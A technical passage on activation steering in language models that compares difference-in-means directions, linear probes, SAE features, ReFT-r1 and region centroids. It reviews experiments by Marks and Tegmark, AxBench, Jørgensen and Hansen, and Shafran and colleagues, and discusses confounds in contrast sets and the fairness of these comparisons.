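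Marks and Tegmark tested whether difference-in-means steers better than a probe in Llama 2 13B and 70B. They made several sets of simple true and false statements. One set has statements about which country a city is in, another has the same statements negated with "not", and two more have comparisons of numbers, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". They also made a set of text that states no facts, in which the last token is either the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely.

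First they looked for where the model stores the truth of a statement. They gave it a false statement about Chicago and replaced individual activations with those from a true statement about Toronto. The activations that mattered were those at the city's name, those just before the answer, and those above the statement's last word and punctuation mark.

They then computed directions from each set and tested them on statements of a different kind, which claim that a Spanish word has a certain English meaning. The prompt contained two such statements with the labels TRUE or FALSE and then a third without a label. For a false third statement, they added the direction to the activations at its end, and for a true one they subtracted it. They measured D, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

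(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D were −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raised it to 0.3 for the false ones, the effect would be 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that the steered model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as the unsteered model labels true ones. The formula for true statements swaps the roles of true and false.

The first number in each table cell is the effect of turning false into true, and the second is the effect of turning true into false.

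| Contrast set | 13B, probe | 13B, difference-in-means | 70B, probe | 70B, difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
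| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The probes and the difference-in-means directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but with the four sets of true and false statements, difference-in-means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. The gap was wide in the smaller model and mostly modest in the larger one. Both exceptions were in the larger model, where the probe was better at making the model treat true statements as false.

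Part of the gap may come from how Marks and Tegmark set the length of each push. They scaled each direction so that adding it moves the average false statement to the average true one, as measured along that direction. The difference-in-means push is therefore as long as the distance between the class means, while a probe's push is that distance times the cosine of the angle between w and v. In the toy example, the probe's push would be (1.22, −0.98), which covers 61% of the gap in the first coordinate. If the angle is wide, as it may well be in thousands of dimensions, the probe's push is much shorter. The table therefore compares a long push along v with a shorter one along w, so we can't tell from it how the two directions would compare at equal length.

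Marks and Tegmark caution that their experiments cannot show whether the direction represents truth or a closely related property, such as being commonly believed, because the statements they use are simple and uncontroversial.

### What the direction inherits from its contrast set

The direction in the last row of the table comes from a contrast set with no true or false statements, and it classified truth worse than chance on some sets. Yet steering the 13-billion-parameter model with it made the model treat false statements as true with an effect of 0.70, nearly as much as the direction from the city statements. Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because true translations are also likely text. Across the Spanish statements, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text. A steering test on these statements alone would make a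 direction for likely text look like a good truth direction.

Contrast sets can introduce the same problem from the other side. Suppose each activation is the sum of a fixed part, a vector c if the concept is present, a vector t if some other property is present, and noise. If a share p₊ of the positive examples and a share p₋ of the negative ones have the other property, then on average

v = c + (p₊ − p₋)t

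If the impatient answer is option B in 90% of a set of questions like the one about ten dollars, then 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the negative ones end in "B". So v = c + 0.8t, where t is the difference between ending in "B" and ending in "A". If t is twice as long as c and at right angles to it, v has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with t and only 0.53 with c, the impatience direction. Adding more questions from the same source would not help, because p₊ − p₋ would stay at 0.8. Test questions from that source would not reveal the mistake either, because steering would make the model choose B more often, and B is usually the impatient answer. Making each letter the impatient answer in half of the questions fixes the problem, because p₊ − p₋ is then zero.

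*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) checks for this problem on AxBench by planting an unwanted topic in the data and measuring the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic's direction. Even without the planted topic, AxBench's positive and negative examples differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the Gemma model that Wu and colleagues wanted to steer wrote the negative ones, so v also includes whatever distinguishes the two models' writing. The examples also differ in subject matter, because the instructions behind the positive examples come from the genre that fits the concept (text, code or mathematics), while those behind the negative examples come from all three.

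Contrast sets that depend on the model's own performance have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines directions for correct reasoning, computed by subtracting the activations on problems the model got wrong from those on problems it got right. In each problem, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the model errs mostly on contradictions, the problems it got right are mostly labelled "follows" and those it got wrong mostly "contradicts". Then v is largely the difference between the two labels, and steering along it favours one answer regardless of the sentences. Directions computed by principal component analysis failed in the same way, so the problem is the contrast set rather than the averaging. Balancing the labels within the right and wrong groups would cancel the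 label difference.

A direction can also miss the intended concept almost entirely. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), models answer questions about social groups, and one option is "unknown." The study compares the usual contrastive direction for bias with a direction designed to change which group the model prefers. Across eleven bias categories, the cosine similarity between the two averaged −0.016. At a steering strength of 8, the contrastive direction changed the measured preference by only 0.004 but raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 0.07. It also lowered accuracy from 0.483 to 0.458 on questions where the text gave the answer. A drop in biased answers could therefore mean only that the model more often declines to choose.

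Marks and Tegmark guarded against several confounds. Each country appears about as often in their false city statements as in the true ones, so ending in "China" doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. They also included negated statements to separate truth from the association between names. "The city of Beijing is in China" is true and contains two closely associated names, but adding "not" makes it false while leaving the association in place. In a contrast set with both kinds of sentence, association is equally common among true and false statements, so it cancels in the difference between their means. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the negations raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85 for false statements and from 0.90 to 0.97 for true ones.

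Mixing different kinds of example has a drawback if the model represents the concept differently in each, because the difference-in-means direction becomes a blend whose weights depend on the mix. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes one difference-in-means direction from affirmative statements, t_A, and another from negated ones, t_N. Its general truth direction is proportional to t_A + t_N. A set with 90% affirmative statements instead gives 0.9t_A + 0.1t_N, which mostly reflects the affirmative statements. With equal shares, and if t_A and t_N are equally long and at right angles, the blend has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and is 29% shorter than either. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false city statements separated along roughly perpendicular directions in the affirmative and negated sets.

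Averaging two opposite directions can cancel most of the vector, which may explain a result that Marks and Tegmark found surprising. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the directions better at classifying the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it cut the effect of difference-in-means from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 for true ones. In that model, the two kinds of comparison separate true from false along opposite directions. Averaging them would leave a short vector that points more purely toward truth, so it would classify well but steer only weakly. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separate true from false along a common direction, and adding the "smaller than" statements changed the effects by no more than 0.02.

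Even with the same questions and labels, the direction depends on how the examples are formatted. Braun computed vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer letter. The average cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. It was low between prompts with the answer letter and prompts without it, probably because choosing an answer requires a different computation from continuing after one. Vectors from all seven types steered the model toward the behaviour on average, and no type was clearly better than the others.

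## The AxBench comparison of learned features with difference-in-means

AxBench extends Templeton and colleagues' comparison of SAE features with difference-in-means from seven concepts to hundreds. It uses a fixed number of examples for each concept, and a language model rates the steered texts. Difference-in-means beat the SAE features, but both did much worse than asking the model to bring up the concept.

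### Concepts, examples and methods

AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia publishes a short machine-written label for each feature. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. Every concept in the benchmark therefore has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it. A list from another source might have included concepts that no feature covers.

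Both models were Google's instruction-tuned versions. Gemma Scope had SAEs only for the base version of the smaller model, so Wu and colleagues used those.

Each concept has 144 training examples, each an instruction with a response. Half are positive examples written by GPT-4o-mini, and half are ordinary responses from Gemma, which are the same for all concepts. A separate test set of about 72 texts per concept also contains "hard negatives", which use a word related to the concept in another sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a hard negative might be about a dental bridge. These texts show whether a direction responds to a word regardless of its meaning. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, so a direction that only detects the difference in style between the two models does not separate them from the positive examples.

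Difference-in-means and the linear probe get their directions from the training examples. The basic SAE method takes the feature whose label supplied the concept, without using the examples. Wu and colleagues added a variant called SAE-A to give SAEs the same information as the other methods. It ignores the feature labels, tries every feature in the SAE on the training examples, and keeps the one that best separates positive examples from negative ones.

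Two other directions are useful for comparison. One is the first principal component of the positive examples, the direction along which their activations vary most. The other is the supervised steering vector, which Wu and colleagues trained by gradient descent for steering alone.

### How AxBench scores detection and steering

For detection, each method gives every token a score, usually the dot product of the token's activation with the direction, and AxBench combines these into one score per text. It then reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

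For steering, the model answers ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a set of requests for testing assistants. It answers each instruction at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens, which makes 140 answers per concept, or 70,000 for one method at one layer. The steering strength α is a preset factor times the largest value that the direction reaches on the detection texts (for SAE features, the maximum listed on Neuronpedia). If the largest dot product is 50, a factor of 0.4 gives α = 20. AxBench uses five of the instructions to choose the best factor for each concept and scores only the answers to the other five, so a factor that did well by luck doesn't inflate the score.

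The judge gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: c for how well it incorporates the concept, i for how well it relates to the instruction, and f for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

with S = 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little less than their ordinary average of 1.67.

The ordinary average and the harmonic mean differ most when a rating is zero. An unsteered model usually gives a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept. If its ratings are 0, 2 and 2, the ordinary average is 1.33, a high score for a model that hasn't been steered, but the harmonic mean is 0. A model steered so strongly that it only repeats "bridge" also gets 0, even though it mentions the concept. A single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

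### Detection results

The table gives averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the labelled SAE feature, with ties counting as half a win.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
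| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE feature chosen by examples (SAE-A) | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

(The running text of the March 2025 version gives win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference-in-means. The figures here are from its table of results, where they match the averages of the four layers.)

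Difference-in-means, the probe and ReFT-r1 detect concepts about equally well, with no statistically significant difference between them. SAE features chosen by their labels do much worse, with an AUROC of 0.695. Choosing the features using examples instead raises the AUROC to 0.917, so for many concepts the SAE had a feature that fitted the label better than the feature that had been given that label.

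Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier on word counts alone, without the model's activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A, so most of these concepts evidently show up in the choice of words. An AUROC above 0.9 on this detection test is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures anything deeper than vocabulary.

For detection, "prompting" means asking the LLM judge how strongly the concept is present in a text, so the AUROC of 0.929 for prompting measures how well the judge's concept ratings agree with the labels. The agreement is good but imperfect, and a three-point scale tends to lower the AUROC because it produces many ties.

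Any given concept is rare in ordinary text. To imitate this, Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, which left about 1% positive, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain the concept, and recall is the share of texts with the concept that the method flags. At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for difference-in-means and from 0.765 to 0.281 for the labelled SAE features. Even the 0.765 was modest, because half of the texts were positive before the addition and flagging every text would have given 0.67. The SAE features lost more than difference-in-means did, although one might have expected them to cope better with rare concepts because training makes them inactive on most text.

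### Steering results

Difference-in-means has a higher average steering score than the labelled SAE features, 0.239 against 0.165, and wins on 58.7% of concepts. Because the lowest score above zero is 1, at least 76% of the difference-in-means answers and at least 83% of the SAE answers must have scored zero. An answer scores zero if the judge finds the concept missing, the instruction ignored or the text not fluent. These failure rates are for the best of 14 steering strengths, which AxBench chose separately for each concept.

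Because so many scores are zero and each concept has only five scored answers, both methods probably score zero on many concepts. These ties pull the win rate toward 50%, so 58.7% may understate how often difference-in-means wins on concepts where at least one method works.

AxBench does not test a random direction, so it is hard to say what score steering with one would get. The score would probably be above zero, since a concept will sometimes turn up in an answer by chance. The first principal component is the closest to a control in the table because it detects the concepts poorly. Its steering score is 0.105. The labelled SAE features score 0.06 higher, and difference-in-means scores 0.134 higher. This comparison is rough because the component comes from texts about the concept and may partly represent it.

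Prompting is much better than either learned features or difference-in-means. An LLM writes a prompt for the concept, and the prompt goes before the instruction in the Gemma model's input. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, also does well. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of additional weights, averages 0.615. Full fine-tuning averages 0.676, though Wu and colleagues ran it only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts per layer.

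The averages hide large differences between layers:

| Steering score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen by examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

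At the earlier layer of each model, difference-in-means scores about 70% higher than the labelled SAE features. At the later layer, its lead is 18% in the smaller model and 13% in the larger one, with win rates of only 55.2% and 52.2%. The lead shrinks because difference-in-means loses 40% of its score in the smaller model and half in the larger one, while the SAE features get only somewhat worse. Testing only layer 31 of the larger model would therefore make the two methods look nearly equal, even though the baseline clearly wins at layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger one.

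Prompting works much better in the larger model, presumably because that model is better at following instructions. Prompting doesn't involve a layer, but its scores differ slightly between layers of the same model because each layer has its own list of concepts. Steering improves only slightly in the larger model. At its best layer, difference-in-means scores 0.297 in the smaller model and 0.322 in the larger one.

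Wu and colleagues also found that a larger steering factor lowers the instruction rating for every method. As the factor increases, the concept rating rises and then falls at the earlier layers, but mostly keeps rising at the later layers.

### ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, also produces one vector w of length 1, and steering again means adding a multiple of it. The difference lies in how Wu and colleagues train w. For each token in a training text, with activation hᵢ, they compute a detection score

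aᵢ = ReLU(w·hᵢ)

They average the k highest scores in the text to get a strength ā, and add w at that strength to every token:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + āw

If a text of four tokens has scores of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0, and k is 2, then ā is 3 and every activation moves by 3w. Gradient descent then adjusts w to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log P(yₜ) + λ Σ aᵢ

The first sum covers the tokens yₜ of the response, and P is the probability the model gives each token while the push is applied. The second sum covers the tokens outside the top k, which contribute 0.5 in this example, and λ is the weight on that sum.

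The first term favours a w that makes the response more likely when added. The amount added depends on the detection scores, so w must also give high scores on the text it is supposed to produce, or nothing will be added. The second term keeps the scores low elsewhere. The same vector is therefore trained for both tasks that AxBench tests, detection and steering.

ReFT-r1 scores 0.543, more than twice as high as difference-in-means, and for any given instruction rating it achieves the highest concept rating of the steering methods. Both methods add a single vector at the same layer, so a single vector can steer better than difference-in-means does. Later entries on the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain score higher still. RePS, another trained method, averages 0.720, and HyperSteer slightly exceeds prompting at the two settings with a reported score.

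Some of ReFT-r1's lead over difference-in-means was to be expected, because Wu and colleagues trained it to do much the same thing that the test measures. DAS had the same advantage in the sentiment experiments.

However, the supervised steering vector has the worst steering score in the table, 0.026, even though Wu and colleagues trained it only to steer. This may be because the benchmark applies it at a different strength. During training, they added the vector at a strength of 1 without fixing its length, while the benchmark multiplies it by a preset factor and by its largest dot product with an activation. If the vector is long, the benchmark could be adding a far larger vector than was ever added in training.

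### Equal detection, unequal steering

The linear probe detects concepts about as well as difference-in-means (0.940 against 0.942) but steers much worse (0.098 against 0.239). It steers worse even than the labelled SAE features, which are much worse detectors. This agrees qualitatively with Marks and Tegmark's result on truth and removes one doubt about it. AxBench gives both directions a length of 1 and tries 14 strengths for each, so the probe did not steer worse merely because its steering vector was too short.

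SAE-A is another such case. Choosing features by example closed most of the gap in detection but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. Wu and colleagues conclude that better classification doesn't directly lead to better steering. SAE-A chooses a feature by how its encoder responds to text, then steers with its decoder vector without checking what that vector does to the output.

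Whether a direction counts as a good feature depends on whether AxBench's detection or steering test is used. The probe is among the best directions at detection, where the labelled SAE features do poorly, but the SAE features are better than the probe at steering. Ranking them overall would require deciding whether a feature is for detection or steering.

### What Wu and colleagues concluded

In the abstract of the published version, Wu and colleagues write that SAEs "are not competitive" on either evaluation. They also conclude that activation steering in general remains far behind prompting and fine-tuning, which they describe as sobering evidence of the limits of current techniques. They take ReFT-r1 as a sign that training for detection and steering together may be the way forward.

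Cost is part of Wu and colleagues' argument. In *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a song about the dispute over SAEs, AxBench co-author Christopher Potts estimates that the computing needed to retrain Gemma Scope would cost more than $200,000. At the price Wu and colleagues report per example, training data for all 16,000 or so concepts on one of their lists would cost less than $140. Gemma Scope covers many more layers than AxBench uses, so the comparison is uneven, but the difference is still very large. Wu and colleagues built and released sets of difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 directions on the scale of 16,000 concepts.

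Potts also objects that Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had no strong baseline, such as a simple prompt. This objection is serious if the aim is to control a model, but it matters less for Templeton and colleagues' question of whether a feature has the function its label suggests. A prompt can make Claude talk about the bridge without showing which direction in its activations represents the bridge. Difference-in-means is a more relevant baseline for their question because, like a learned feature, it proposes a direction.

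The simpler methods, such as difference-in-means, need someone to name the concept first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that these methods and SAEs can complement each other. In AxBench, for example, the concepts for which they computed difference-in-means directions came from SAE features.

Wu and colleagues also concede that the poor SAE results are at least partly due to Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A steering score depends on both the feature and its label. If a feature represents formal apologies but is labelled "the word 'regret'", steering with it may produce perfect formal apologies and still get a concept rating of 0.

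If wrong labels were the main problem, we would expect features that match the concept better to steer better, but the features SAE-A selected did not. However, SAE-A selected features only for detection, so the SAEs may contain untested features that steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen later found that SAE features could come close to LoRA's score on AxBench when they selected and labelled the features with their own supervised procedure.

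## Whether the comparison is fair to learned features

An SAE feature can get a low steering score even if its direction is a good one. The feature's label may be inaccurate, the SAE may contain a better feature for the concept than the one the experimenters picked, or they may have steered at the wrong strength. The difference-in-means direction also has an advantage, because experimenters compute it from examples of the same concept that the judge scores. A loss is evidence against the learned direction only to the extent that these four factors can't explain it.

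### Four explanations for a loss

A wrong label lowers the learned feature's score but not the baseline's. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples to fit the label, so the difference-in-means direction fits it too, whatever the feature does. Even a slightly wrong label can reduce a feature's score to 0. Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma with a feature labelled "ornithology" and asked for the history of Walt Disney. The answer described Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave it a concept rating of 0, perhaps because the text is about a bird rather than the study of birds, which made the overall score 0. With the label "birds" and a concept rating of 2, the same answer would have scored 1.2.

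Poor labels seem to be common. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) took 50 activations from a large collection of text and checked whether the Neuronpedia description of each active SAE feature was related to the text. On average, about 75% of the active features failed this check. Shafran and colleagues treat this as evidence against SAEs, but a good feature with a bad description would also fail.

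A learned feature could also lose the comparison because the wrong feature was picked. Wu and colleagues addressed this with SAE-A, which uses the SAE feature that best detects each concept, and steering did not improve. Other selection rules might still work better. In its research notes for May 2026, Anthropic reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

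In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors down into SAE features. The vectors came from four steering methods at five layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, for 950 concepts. If a concept's steering vector and its SAE feature had nearly the same direction, the feature should rank high in the breakdown. It was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The feature labels may be wrong, or the SAE may spread the concept over several features. The breakdown may also be unreliable, because SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, and a steering vector isn't an activation. For instance, an SAE can't give a feature a negative value, but a difference between two averages is negative for anything that is stronger in the examples without the concept.

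Steering strength is less likely to explain the AxBench result, because Wu and colleagues tuned it for each concept in the same way for every method.

Difference-in-means would keep its advantage from labelled examples even with perfect labels, features and steering strengths. AxBench's contrast sets and its steering test both consist of instructions with responses, so the difference-in-means direction reflects how the concept appears in this kind of text. An SAE has to cover everything in its training data with one dictionary.

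### Labelling features from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to remove the disadvantages of label, selection and strength. They used posts from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network covering subjects such as cooking, law and physics. The concepts were the topic tags that users give their posts, such as "baseball".

The researchers ran the posts and the comments below them through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. At each of two layers, they used an SAE with about 131,000 features and recorded the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had the tag. They tried 19 thresholds, from 5% to 95%, and kept the best one for each feature-tag pair.

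To measure how well a feature matched a tag, they used a calibrated F1 score. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for different tags aren't comparable. The calibrated version is the F1 that the feature would have if the tag applied to a fixed share of posts, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to one in a thousand. Let r be the share of tagged posts that the feature flags, and q the share of other posts that it flags. The score is then

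F = 2r / (1 + r + 999q)

A feature that flags 60% of the baseball posts and 0.1% of the others scores 0.46, while one that flags 90% of the baseball posts and 1% of the others scores 0.15. So the procedure tends to pick features that are active on almost nothing except the topic, even if they miss many posts about it.

Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped tags that occurred in fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, which predicts how well a feature will steer. They kept the best 50 of the remaining feature-tag pairs.

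They steered by clamping each feature to 20 values and tested each value on 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions. To choose the strength fairly, they split the instructions into four groups, picked the best value on three and scored it on the fourth. They repeated this with different splits and averaged the results. They modelled the judge and the three ratings on AxBench.

On several forums, the average score was about as high as the one Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but prompting still scored higher. An answer could score well and still be odd. When the model was steered with the "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5 out of 2. With the "China" feature, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored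 the instruction.

Jørgensen and Hansen set some of the procedure's parameters based on how well the selected features steered, but only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums. Layer 17 and the other four forums therefore allowed a cleaner test. The results varied between forums, but the overall pattern was similar. The procedure did not transfer to Llama 3.1 8B, which they couldn't steer well with a public set of SAEs for that model.

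### Which change raised the scores

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one value for all features, and present their own choice of a separate strength for each feature as a departure from it. They also evaluated 100 randomly chosen features using the features' Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. This suggests that strength mattered little, because if better-chosen strengths were the main improvement, these features should have scored higher too.

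Jørgensen and Hansen also used sparser SAEs than AxBench did. They chose the sparsest ones available, with an average of only 10 or 11 features active per token. Earlier work had suggested that such sparse SAEs steer better, but the scores hardly changed when Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the experiment with less sparse ones. The output score also made only a modest difference.

Selection seems to have mattered more. In another comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia labels for both their selected features and random ones. The selected features steered better, even when the output score was not used to select them, so the new labels cannot be the only cause of the improvement.

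SAE-A also selected features by detection, but its steering did not improve. The results may differ because SAE-A needed a feature for every concept on AxBench's list. Jørgensen and Hansen could drop a tag if no feature matched it well, so they were selecting concepts as well as features. Requiring enough posts per tag had a similar effect. They suggest that this requirement favours topics that are popular everywhere, which an SAE is more likely to have learned.

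The tags were also easier concepts than many of AxBench's. Prompting scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia labels, possibly because the model could interpret the simpler labels more easily. Jørgensen and Hansen considered whether the judge could also interpret the tags more easily. That should have raised the concept ratings for prompting and feature steering by similar amounts, but the gap between them mostly closed. This is a reasonable argument that the features matched their new labels better, but it is weakened by the maximum concept rating of 2, which left prompting less room to improve.

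### The baseline that the rebuttal left out

Jørgensen and Hansen's paper describes no run of difference-in-means on the Stack Exchange tags, although its title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Except for prompting and the random SAE features, the scores for other methods come from AxBench, which has different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, so LoRA and difference-in-means might have done so too. "About as good as LoRA" therefore means that SAE features scored about as high on an easier list of concepts as LoRA did on a harder one.

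Running the baseline would have taken little extra work, because Jørgensen and Hansen already had the activations for posts with and without each tag.

Any filter used to drop concepts should also be applied to the baseline. Suppose a method scores 1.2 on 20 out of 100 concepts and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.24, close to what difference-in-means scored in AxBench. A filter that kept 25 concepts, including all 20 successes, would raise the average to 0.96 without changing any directions. Filtering by output score had only a modest effect here, but requiring a close match between feature and tag is also a filter, probably a strong one. With 50 pairs from each of eleven forums, the study tested at most 550 pairs per layer, or about 0.4% of the SAE's features.

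The experiment shows that training without labels can produce directions that steer well for a recognisable concept, which AxBench's averages might lead readers to doubt. A test of whether these directions steer better than difference-in-means would have to run both on the same tags, with the same labelled posts, strengths and filters.

### Steering toward a region

Shafran and colleagues compared SAEs and difference-in-means with a method that, like SAEs, trains without labels, but divides activation space into regions instead of looking for feature directions. Each region has a centre, called the centroid, and ten directions along which its activations vary most. They trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each on 100 million activations. Some regions correspond to a single word, such as "National", and others to a broad theme, such as films.

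To steer toward a region, they move the activation part of the way to its centroid μ:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

Steering toward a centroid μ adds α(μ − h) to an activation h. For example, with h = (2, 1), μ = (4, 5) and α = 0.5, the result is (3, 3). The direction of the change depends on the starting activation, and at α = 1 every activation moves to the centroid. Difference-in-means adds the same vector to every activation, and a large α can push activations far outside their usual range. A centroid is roughly the mean activation over a cluster of similar contexts, so it resembles the mean of the positive examples in difference-in-means but doesn't require labeled examples.

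The test was a simplified form of AxBench. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and the presence of the concept. At two layers in each model, Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 centroids or features and tried 15 strengths with eight continuations each. In Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice as high as for the other two methods. In Llama, it was about a third higher on average, with layer 8 as an exception. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve scores. ReFT-r1 and prompting did better than all three methods.

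Here the four explanations favour the new method. The researchers scored centroids on descriptions of the centroids' own regions and SAE features on their Neuronpedia labels. They scored difference-in-means on the same SAE labels, after generating 72 positive and 72 neutral examples from each label. The centroids were therefore tested on different, possibly easier, concepts than the other two methods. If a region collects uses of one word, the output needs little more than that word to match the region's description. The researchers also reported the best of the 15 strengths without testing it on fresh continuations, which inflates every method's scores.

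Another experiment in the same paper compares the methods on more equal terms. It uses MIB, a benchmark for locating information inside models, which tests every method on the same concepts. In each of four tasks, the aim is to find and change only the part of the activation that carries a particular piece of information. In three of them, the model answers questions about places, and the information is the continent, the country or the language. In the fourth, it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A mask trained on labelled examples selects which SAE features or other components to change, so the selection doesn't depend on Neuronpedia's labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

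| Model and task | SAE features | Raw coordinates | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
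| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

"Raw coordinates" means that the mask selects among the activation's own entries, without a learned dictionary. SAE features beat raw coordinates in only two of the eight comparisons, by 2.0 and 0.9 points, and DAS beat SAE features every time. Labels, selection by hand and badly chosen strengths can't explain these losses. The regions had an advantage, because Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's training data, while the SAEs were general-purpose. The benchmark results don't include difference-in-means, and changing one fact about a place is a different task from making a text mention a topic. Still, these results are the best evidence here that the problem lies partly in the SAE features themselves.

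### Neurons as steering vectors

Directions can also come from the model's own weights. Each neuron in a layer's feed-forward part adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these vectors to steer models with public weights. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

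A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The chosen vectors steered the models "about as well as trained methods". The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search.

A neuron's vector needs no contrast set or dictionary, so this result is a reason to look at how directions are chosen rather than how they are trained. An SAE feature chosen at random under an automatic label is much less likely to steer well than a neuron that an agent chose for the task after reading about its inputs and effects. For a fair comparison, the same agent would have to choose the SAE features. The agent also needs to know which behaviour to look for, so this kind of steering test depends on someone naming the concept, as difference-in-means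 does.

### Why the baseline is a floor

A method that requires far more computation than difference-in-means should beat it on some task that matters or offer another benefit. The baseline is therefore a minimum standard. It does not show how well the best direction would steer, so an SAE feature that matched it could still steer much worse than the best direction.

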